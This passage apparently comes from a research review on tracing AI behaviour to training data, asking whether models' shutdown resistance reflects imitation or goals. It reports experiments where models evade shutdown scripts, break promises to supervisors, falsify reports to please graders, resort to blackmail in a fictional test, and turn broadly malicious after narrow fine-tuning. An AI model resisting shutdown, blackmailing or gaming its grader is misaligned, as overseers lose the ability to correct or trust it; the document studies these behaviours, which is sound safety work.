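Refining a prediction means adjusting next-token probabilities, which can change a "yes" to a "no" as well as swap one synonym for another. The layer-skipping tests kept the text fixed, so they didn't measure what happens when a changed probability leads the model to write a different word. In a real conversation, the model takes that word back in as input at the lowest layer, and everything after it may change. An upper layer could therefore determine whether the assistant refuses, even if it computes nothing that later layers reuse.

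### Changing the data and watching a component form

None of these interventions on a finished model shows which training texts made the model work that way. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* links single components, mostly induction heads, to the training texts that made them work as they do. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, it raises the probability of "B".

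The method uses the usual influence formula but replaces the answer's log-probability with a measure of how well the head performs its function, and restricts the gradients and the curvature to the head's own weights. The researchers measured this on random token sequences with repeats, so memorised phrases could not raise the head's score.

They then tested the scores while pretraining four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. During the period when the heads normally form, they either ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, or trained on extra copies of those texts. Leaving the texts out delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had little effect.

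This experiment supports a stronger conclusion than a depth profile does. The researchers changed the data and observed the component as it formed, with a control for the amount of text, rather than only estimating an effect. They defined the component by what it does, rather than assuming that everything in one third of the network has the same function. They also studied the stage of training when the mechanism first appears, which scores computed only from a finished model can miss.

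Many of the influential texts were repetitive LaTeX, XML or database entries, and some were nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". Most had no subject matter resembling the behaviour, so a person looking for a shared theme would have discarded them. They seem to have mattered because they frequently trained the model to continue a repeated pattern. High-scoring texts for one induction head also affected others, so the effect was not specific to a single head.

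The distinction between abstracting and copying fits some mechanisms poorly. Induction heads copy, but they can copy sequences that were not in the training data, which requires a general rule. Tracing that rule to the training texts that produced it therefore does not show whether a particular answer uses it to repeat a phrase or to do something more flexible.

The experiment also doesn't show that the heads needed the high-scoring texts to form. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the intervention, and they still developed when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the texts in the period. The high-scoring texts mainly changed how quickly the heads formed. The scores also omit indirect effects, such as when a text trains an earlier head that the induction head depends on. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers examined high-scoring texts but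 did not retrain the models. A similar study of shutdown refusal would first need a measure of the mechanism behind the refusal, and nobody has a measure that distinguishes a goal from imitation.

A removal test bears on abstraction only if it compares different kinds of text. Dai and colleagues did this for grammar. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences did less damage than removing the 60,000 most influential ones, so shared words can't explain the effect. For the five constructions common enough to test, even removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction itself did less damage, though many other examples of it could remain in the data. Removing the influential sentences for one construction also lowered accuracy on related constructions by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 for unrelated ones, as one would expect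 if the model had learned something that related constructions share. Such comparisons are fairly easy for grammar, because a parser can check which sentences have the relevant structure. For a pattern like "machines plead for their lives", researchers would have to decide which stories fit before removing them.

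## Can depth tell imitation from a goal when a model resists shutdown?

A peak of influence in the middle layers is some evidence that an assistant did not copy its refusal word for word from the training data. It helps little with the harder question of whether the assistant was imitating a character or pursuing a goal, because either could produce that peak. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the refusal was imitation, but they based this on the content of the influential texts, not on the layers.

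### Three answers and the texts behind them

The answers came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant, which often talked like a misaligned AI and then added that this was unrealistic or unethical. In one answer, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In the "paperclips" query, a user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and suggests thinking "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant proposes a massive automated factory that runs until resources are exhausted and is defended against attempts to stop production. In the "superintelligent" query, the user only asks about the assistant's goals, and its answer includes gaining power and defending itself against humans.

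The paperclips answer is the weakest evidence about any aims the assistant may have, because the user asked it to play the role and the answer follows a famous thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclip production at any cost. The other two answers are less scripted, though films have similar scenes in which a machine is asked whether it consents to a shutdown.

The influential texts for the small model mostly shared only words with these answers, while those for the large model shared themes. The table gives one of the most influential texts for each query.

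| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A history of Anglican churches in the American colonies | A novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, learns that the crew must leave |
| Paperclips | The word "paper", over and over | An essay suggesting that an AI might hide its abilities until humans could no longer interfere |
| Superintelligent | Tips on hacking Minecraft servers, with a line about defending yourself against "other hostile players" | An article on why a coffee-fetching robot would disable its off switch |

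For the large model, the training texts that most influenced the refusal were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with some wish to survive. The texts that most influenced the other two answers were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

Two of the texts that influenced the large model's refusal have no machines in them. In one, a man dying of thirst in a desert faces a snake, and in the other, the parts of a chronically ill body argue with one another. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme, the wish to go on living when the end may be near. They regard the refusal as a striking case of abstract generalisation, from a human's survival instinct to an AI's.

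That may be right about the desert story, but it fits the illness text less well. In that text, a speaker called "Depression" suggests lying still enough to stop breathing. Like the query, the text is a dialogue with labelled speakers, and Kim and colleagues found that gradients can depend more on an answer's form than on its subject. The text also came from a separate search that first selected texts sharing distinctive words with the query. Format and wording may therefore explain some of its influence.

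Grosse and colleagues saw no near-identical sentences, although the same search should have been good at finding copied ones. They concluded that the assistant was imitating, at a high level of abstraction, examples and descriptions of how such agents behave.

### How far does Occam's razor go?

Grosse and colleagues considered a rival explanation, that the model represents an agent in detail and plans on its behalf. It might then refuse a shutdown as an instrumental subgoal, an aim that serves a further aim. They reasoned that, if so, the influential texts should include some about complex plans, but they found none. They call this only "weak evidence" against planning, because a model could learn to plan from so many texts that no single one would rank highly.

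Finding no texts about plans might be only weak evidence of imitation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of this finding is 0.95 if the model is imitating and 0.80 if it is planning. The finding then favours imitation by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so even odds would become 1.2 to 1.

Their other results make the argument a little stronger. For a maths word problem, the texts that influenced the large model included solutions to similar problems, and for an obfuscated search program they included a binary search in Java. So general skills can have recognisable sources. But planning has no standard form. A model might learn it from recipes, chess commentary or guides to computer games, and a reader looking for the source of a refusal could easily overlook them.

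Grosse and colleagues then appeal to Occam's razor. Since imitation explains the answers, they see no need to postulate sophisticated planning or agent representations as well. That is a sensible default for these answers, because each is a single reply to a single question, and a model can write "I do not consent" without a plan. The paperclips answer is itself a plan, but it closely resembles those in the articles the model was trained on. The argument would be much weaker for a behaviour that no text describes, such as quietly deleting a scheduled job that would switch the assistant off.

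Imitation this abstract is also not obviously the simpler hypothesis. Representing what Hal wants and knows helps a model predict what Hal will say next. A model that can apply such a character to a new conversation may already have much of the machinery that the imitation hypothesis is supposed to do without.

Model size is another reason for caution. Grosse and colleagues scored smaller models than the one behind the assistant, and influence changed so much with size that they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to that larger model.

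### What each explanation predicts about depth

If the assistant copied its refusal, the 2023 results suggest that influence should be strongest in the lower and upper layers, although studies of memorised text give this only mixed support. If it was imitating a type of character, the relevant texts should share the conversation's situation and theme, so their influence should be strongest in the middle layers.

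A goal of staying switched on would probably show up at the same depth. To act on it, a model would have to recognise that "shut down", "decommission" and "free up this server" can all mean the end of its own operation, which is as abstract as recognising a theme. There is no evidence yet that a goal would instead show up higher in the network, closer to the choice of action, or that its influence would be spread more evenly because many kinds of text would bear on it.

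Suppose imitation and a goal make the same prediction, and a researcher who starts with the invented probabilities in the second column of this table finds a peak in the middle layers. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of such a peak under that explanation, then divides each product by their total, 0.73, so that the results add up to 1.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a middle-layer peak | Product | Probability after |
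|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abstract imitation | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Generalised goal | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Copying becomes much less likely, but imitation remains 3.5 times as likely as a goal:

$$\frac{P(\text{imitation}\mid\text{peak})}{P(\text{goal}\mid\text{peak})}=\frac{0.70}{0.20}\times\frac{0.8}{0.8}=3.5$$

The probability of a goal rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22. The peak contains no sign of a goal, and the probability rises only because copying has become less likely relative to both other explanations.

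The 0.1 chance that copying produces a middle-layer peak may also be too low. In the smallest model, influence for most role-play queries leaned towards the middle layers even though the most influential texts matched the answers mainly in wording. If copying produced a middle-layer peak half the time, observing one would lower the probability of copying only from 0.10 to 0.06, and the ratio of imitation to goal would still be 3.5.

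That ratio can change only if the last two likelihoods differ. If a goal produced a middle-layer peak with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8, imitation would become seven times as likely as a goal. To justify such a number, researchers would need models whose mechanism they already knew. They could train some models to pursue an objective and others to play a character, so that both gave the same refusal in the same length and format. They would then compute the influence at each layer for each model and check whether the profiles differed consistently across training runs and types of model.

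It is hard to know that a model has a goal and isn't just playing a very consistent role. Researchers would have to check how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. But if they had a reliable test of this, they could apply it directly to the assistant, and the depth profile would be useful mainly as a substitute that takes less work.

### A goal can come from a story

Suppose a woman reads a novel set in a slaughterhouse and stops eating meat. A perfect attribution method would identify the novel as the source of her decision, but we would be wrong to conclude that she is imitating one of its characters when she orders a vegetarian lunch ten years later.

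Similarly, a model might learn from the article about the coffee robot that AIs in articles talk about survival. Or it might learn the argument that a machine can't finish a task if it has been shut down, and apply that argument to its own tasks. The passage would influence the model in both cases, quite possibly through the same layers, so knowing that a behaviour came from the passage doesn't show whether the model is imitating it or applying its argument.

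A model can plan on behalf of a character it is only imitating, so its answers in that role may be the same as those of a model that has the character's goal itself. The two should differ when the role changes, because only a goal of the model's own would persist.

Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research into "peer preservation", where AI models act to keep other models running. One suggested explanation is that the models reproduce patterns from human data, which is full of people protecting one another. Another is "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Both could be true, because the first is about the behaviour's source and the second is about the mechanism that now produces it.

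A model can also resist shutdown for reasons other than imitation or a wish to survive. Gupta and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can come from following ambiguous instructions, from role-play, from a habit that training rewarded, such as finishing the task, or from a genuine internal goal. The Bayesian example leaves out ambiguous instructions and habit, and nobody knows what depth profile either would have.

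### When the training text is the model's own

The 2023 scores are for pretrained models, but an assistant's resistance to shutdown may develop later, in reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model could learn to protect a task from interruption this way, even if no story about robots contributed. It would be learning from its own earlier attempts, known as rollouts.

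*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution methods can find the rollouts that taught a model a behaviour. It introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for planting a behaviour with a known cause and then checking what the methods recover. Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model had a short warm-up on ten examples, followed by 1,000 steps of RL. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

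These rollouts affected the behaviour. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without them made the response 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

The attribution methods did about as well as ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, which takes no account of the behaviour. Of the rollouts the methods ranked highest, 38 to 42 per cent were correct, compared with about 9 per cent by chance. Ranking by gradient size achieved 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. This form of RL learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and the planted bonus created such differences. The training steps with the bonus therefore tended to have larger gradients, whatever the model was learning from them.

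Picking out individual rollouts was harder still. Fluent answers were more likely to contain the behaviour, so Nautiyal corrected for fluency and then measured how often a method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it. Guessing would give 0.50. In three training runs with identical settings, the direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. The scores varied too much for a single run to show how well either method works. When the second model generated a fresh set of answers, the direction score fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

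One signal did hold in all three runs. The gradient at the "QZXBT" tokens pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from real responses containing the behaviour, but not in the direction of a target made by putting the word at the start of a reply. This is encouraging for behaviours tied to a particular word, but resistance to shutdown is not tied to one word and can take many forms.

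Nautiyal did not test EK-FAC or divide the scores by layer, so the results don't show that layerwise attribution fails in RL. They do suggest comparing it, as a control, with a ranking of layers by gradient size alone. Some layers may have larger gradients whatever the behaviour, and those layers would tend to receive a large share of the influence. A peak in the middle layers would be informative only if the gradient ranking did not show it too.

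### Do models resist shutdown in order to survive?

Researchers can also put a model in a working environment and observe what it does. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

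OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

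Rajamanoharan and Nanda offered a less dramatic explanation in 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The user has asked for the maths answers, and the shutdown would prevent the model from delivering them, so the model has to guess which matters more. They ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure that counted anything other than immediately running the command as non-compliance:

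| What the model learned from the prompt or environment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

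Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting, over 500 runs each. In the runs where Gemini had the warning and still didn't comply, its written reasoning included statements that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

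Resistance did not increase when a model faced deletion or replacement by a newer model. It should have increased if the model wanted to survive, or if it was imitating the machines of science fiction, since being replaced by a newer model makes a better story. However, an explicit instruction might be strong enough to override either tendency. The Google DeepMind team concludes that this environment is too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence of self-preservation, but does not rule out a mild preference for it. The team did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most persistently.

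A commenter on their post objected that the resistance still reflects a worrying kind of reasoning. In the commenter's view, the model works out that it can't finish its task if it is shut down, and clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. Someone replied that the model didn't need a general tendency to preserve itself, because avoiding this shutdown to finish this task fully explains the data. The commenter answered that this narrower explanation is the problem, because the same reasoning applies to almost any task.

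Both sides seem to accept that the model is pursuing the goal its user set. Asking whether the behaviour is imitation or a goal is therefore incomplete unless we specify which goal. An assistant may resist shutdown to finish a list of sums without drawing on stories about robots or wanting to live, and the training texts that influence it might be about persistence in solving problems.

Thorstad adds that the experiments used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from one model. The experiments are good evidence that some models sometimes get around a shutdown, but much weaker evidence about why they do it.

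### Changing what a model believes

If a model has a goal, its behaviour should depend on what it believes will achieve that goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether a model tries to please its grader. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows.

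The researchers train the belief into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may realise it is being tested. They give two authorities conflicting preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't be copying its response from them.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete a coding task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The pattern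 was the same in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint also followed the grader more on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during RL. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. These findings are much closer to evidence of a generalised goal than any depth profile is, because one disposition explains the choices about quotation marks, promises and false reports.

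This evidence doesn't fully rule out imitation. Pretraining data includes many texts about AIs that game their rewards, and documents about graders might prompt a model to play that part. But the early and late checkpoints were trained on the same pretraining data, so RL must have changed something, either a goal or the model's readiness to play that part. Højmark and colleagues also don't try to distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

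The evidence comes from a single RL run, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. The researchers checked it on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that they had each trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also ran a more independent check on two other models that Redwood Research had trained by RL and that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Cheating increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

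The same approach could be used to study resistance to shutdown. Researchers might teach one copy of an assistant that a routine command called "archive" pauses it, and another that the command erases it, then give both a dull administrative task that requires running the command. If only the second copy avoided the command, imitation of dramatic shutdown scenes would be a poor explanation.

### Changing the stories

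Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, instead changed the texts a model learns from. They were trying to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where the model reads emails revealing that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably from science fiction.

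In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the misbehaviour came from the model's own goal, a new name shouldn't matter much, so this result favours imitation of a character. It isn't decisive, because safety training might have taught the model to hold back when it is called Claude without changing an underlying goal. The model also still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

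The researchers then trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger set combining stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

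This is causal evidence that stories can shape the behaviour, whereas influence scores only estimate such an effect. However, the researchers added good stories and did not remove bad ones. Good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so the link to science fiction is still an inference.

Another result counts against the simplest kind of imitation, in which the model follows the most similar scene it knows. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked just as well. If the model had been imitating in this simple way, the near-identical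 scenes should have been enough without the reasons. It seems to have learned something broader from the reasons, though that could be a character, a set of values or both.

RL seems to have had the opposite effect here from the one Højmark and colleagues found, but Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, while the o3 run rewarded success at tasks. They also don't expect their stories and documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

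The reasoning that models wrote before choosing blackmail perhaps best illustrates why knowing where a behaviour came from doesn't tell us which mechanism produces it. In one example, a model that the scenario has given the goal of serving American interests reasons that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, that it therefore has to prevent the decommissioning, and that the affair gives it leverage. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what caused an action. But if the researchers are right that the character comes from stories, that character reasons from ends to means, so imitating it already involves the kind of planning that Grosse and colleagues treated as the alternative to imitation.

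## What does emergent misalignment show about depth and generalisation?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

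Emergent misalignment is a useful test of abstraction because researchers know what data they added. The fine-tuning set has only a few thousand examples on one subject, whereas the sources of the shutdown refusal were somewhere in an enormous body of pretraining text. Researchers can remove some of the examples, retrain the model and see whether the broad behaviour changes. The model is also unlikely to be copying from those examples, since advice about cars contains no plans for robbing banks. However, it may also draw on its pretraining, so the fine-tuning data may not be the only source of the behaviour.

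### Persona directions and where researchers found them

Many researchers describe the change as a shift along a persona direction. In the simplest version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a persona vector, they average a layer's activations over responses that show a trait and over responses that don't, then take the difference:

$$v_\ell=\overline{h_\ell}(\text{trait})-\overline{h_\ell}(\text{no trait})$$

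To test whether the direction $v_\ell$ affects behaviour, they steer the model by adding a multiple of it to the running vector, giving $h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$. A positive $\alpha$ should bring out the trait and a negative one should suppress it.

Wang and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on one middle layer of GPT-4o and compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They then tested the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most by steering with them, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from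 the aligned ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later studied middle-layer features that become less active after training on bad advice.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four open models. The table compares the misalignment they report from fine-tuning with the most they got by steering a healthy model with one feature while keeping at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

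| Model | Number of layers | Layer steered | Misaligned answers, steering | Misaligned answers, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 31 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 20 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 15 | 16% | 25% |

A fifth of the features selected for steering caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. All the features that caused misalignment were in the layers listed here, which are in the middle third of the model.

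The apparently good support for the middle layers partly reflects which layers people searched. Wang and colleagues had an autoencoder for one layer. Vetter and colleagues used public autoencoders and tried two or three layers per model, because searching every layer would have taken too much compute. Their choice wasn't arbitrary, since steering at the other layers they tried had much weaker effects. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) had already narrowed their search in Llama to layer 11.

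Steering also shows what a direction can do, which may differ from what it does in the fine-tuned model. In Gemma 3, steering with one feature caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning had. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature most effective at causing misalignment in aligned models didn't reliably remove it from misaligned ones.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. At every layer, they measured how much closer fine-tuning had moved the activations to a misaligned direction. For medical and financial advice, the shift was largest at layer 23, which is the last layer of the middle third when counting from 0. For sports advice, the shift was 0.0001 larger at the model's last layer than at layer 23.

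They then searched the layers below it for attention heads that contributed to the shift. Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 were among the top five for all three kinds of advice. When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced, misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for medical advice, from 50.7 to 12.5 for financial advice and from 41.7 to 11.1 for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it is better evidence than steering because it removes part of what fine-tuning changed.

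Haseeb and Tahir's result doesn't rule out the upper third of the layers, because they searched for attention heads only below layer 23. They also warn that the layer they traced from doesn't show where misalignment first arises.

### Does a narrow solution have a different depth?

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. If this narrow solution mainly changed the upper layers, and the broad solution of becoming generally misaligned mainly changed the middle layers, depth would help to tell them apart. The experiments so far provide more evidence about direction than about depth.

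Changing a single layer can make a model broadly misaligned. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues showed this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter alongside them. They used the simplest possible adapter, on a single weight matrix.

The narrow solution, in which the model learns the bad advice but stays aligned on other questions, seems harder to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned on other questions. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest gain in alignment was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. However, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that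 earlier researchers obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. LoRA made the model broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning, which updates the model's own weights, did not. The cosine between the change in activations and a persona direction was +0.17 for the smallest LoRA adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so on this measure the adapter moved the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On an independent probe, both methods moved the model away from the persona, and full fine-tuning moved it further. The order of the two methods is therefore more reliable than the signs of the cosines.

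The result may also be specific to that model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four other models on insecure code and did get broad misalignment.

Two broadly misaligned models can also have different misalignment directions at the same layer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Olmo 3.1 32B on different data. The misalignment directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction at layer 32 reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction at that layer raised it to 15.3 per cent. Knowing the layer would not have helped predict which intervention would work.

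This also limits what we can conclude from the shared attention heads. In all three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets, people ask for advice, so the overlap may come as much from the form of the data as from misalignment in general.

### Removing some of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice to find out whether every harmful example contributes equally to misalignment. They used influence functions to estimate each example's contribution to misaligned answers on 44 general questions.

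To build their query, they sampled ten answers to each question and had another model score how well aligned each answer was. They then combined the answers' gradients, weighting each by the difference between that answer's score and the average for its question. Features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, therefore largely cancel out, as shared wording did in Dai and colleagues' grammar queries.

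They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | almost unchanged |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |
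| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The scores therefore predict something about training that a harmfulness rating mostly does not. The five-point fall is small, but the examples are highly redundant, since training on a random 5 per cent of them produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of them.

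What makes an example influential is much less clear. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but the correlation with influence was only moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation.

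The printed examples differ noticeably in how absurd their advice is. One of the most influential tells a paralegal who wants to work in software to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential recommends an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. However, Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice, so these examples don't establish that absurd advice does the most damage. Their grading may explain some of this result, since they counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned.

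Influence also depends on the model. For career and educational advice, influence scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from separate training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. If an example's influence came only from its theme or how harmful it was, scores from different models should correlate much more strongly. So its influence must depend partly on how it relates to what a particular model has already learned.

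Some examples may increase broad misalignment simply because they teach bad advice more effectively, which could explain part of the effect. A model trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad career advice just under 80 per cent of the time instead of about 95. Paulo and colleagues didn't divide their scores by layer, so their experiment supports influence functions but not any claim about depth.

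### Replacing the answer with a direction

*Concept Influence* deals with surface overlap by changing what the influence score measures. It keeps $H^{-1}r$, the change in the weights that a training text would cause, but replaces the answer's gradient with the gradient of activity along a chosen direction $v$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{concept influence}=\big(\nabla_\theta\,[\,v\cdot a_\ell(x)\,]\big)^\top H^{-1}r$$

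Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a test input $x$. A training text scores highly if more training on it would push that activation further along $v$, regardless of what the model then outputs.

In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method attributed most influence to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. When an "evil" direction was used instead of the answer, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

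The researchers tested the method on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and mathematics, in which half the examples were harmful. Removing the examples with the highest concept influence reduced the model's "evil" score more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent often made the model much worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

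On real conversations between people and assistants, the advantage was less consistent. When the researchers kept less than a tenth of the data, concept influence did slightly worse than the standard method. The best result came from a much faster method that only measures how far each example's activations already point along $v$. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data were faulty maths solutions.

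These retraining results are good evidence that researchers can use a direction to identify the training examples behind a broad behaviour. The top texts also match the theme, but this is much weaker evidence that the model has abstracted, because the researchers chose the theme when they chose $v$.

The choice of layer also matters, because weights above layer $\ell$ can't change the activation at layer $\ell$. Their gradient is zero, so no text can have influence through them. The researchers fixed the direction at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, which in Llama excludes roughly the upper half of the network. Dividing these scores by layer would therefore show no influence near the output, however much the upper layers had learned from the data. Layer 20 is in Qwen's upper third, whereas Vetter and colleagues steered the same model at layer 15.

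In one of the paper's checks, scores computed from only every fifth or sixth layer usually correlated above 0.9 with scores from all the layers, though the correlation was 0.6 to 0.7 for medical advice and mathematics. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to rank these examples similarly. But each sample of layers spanned the whole network, so the check doesn't show whether the lower, middle and upper thirds agree.

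### Texts with the right theme are not enough

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the persona features back to pretraining. Their models' training data are secret, so they searched a million web documents from an open collection for those that activated the features most. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic writing on many subjects.

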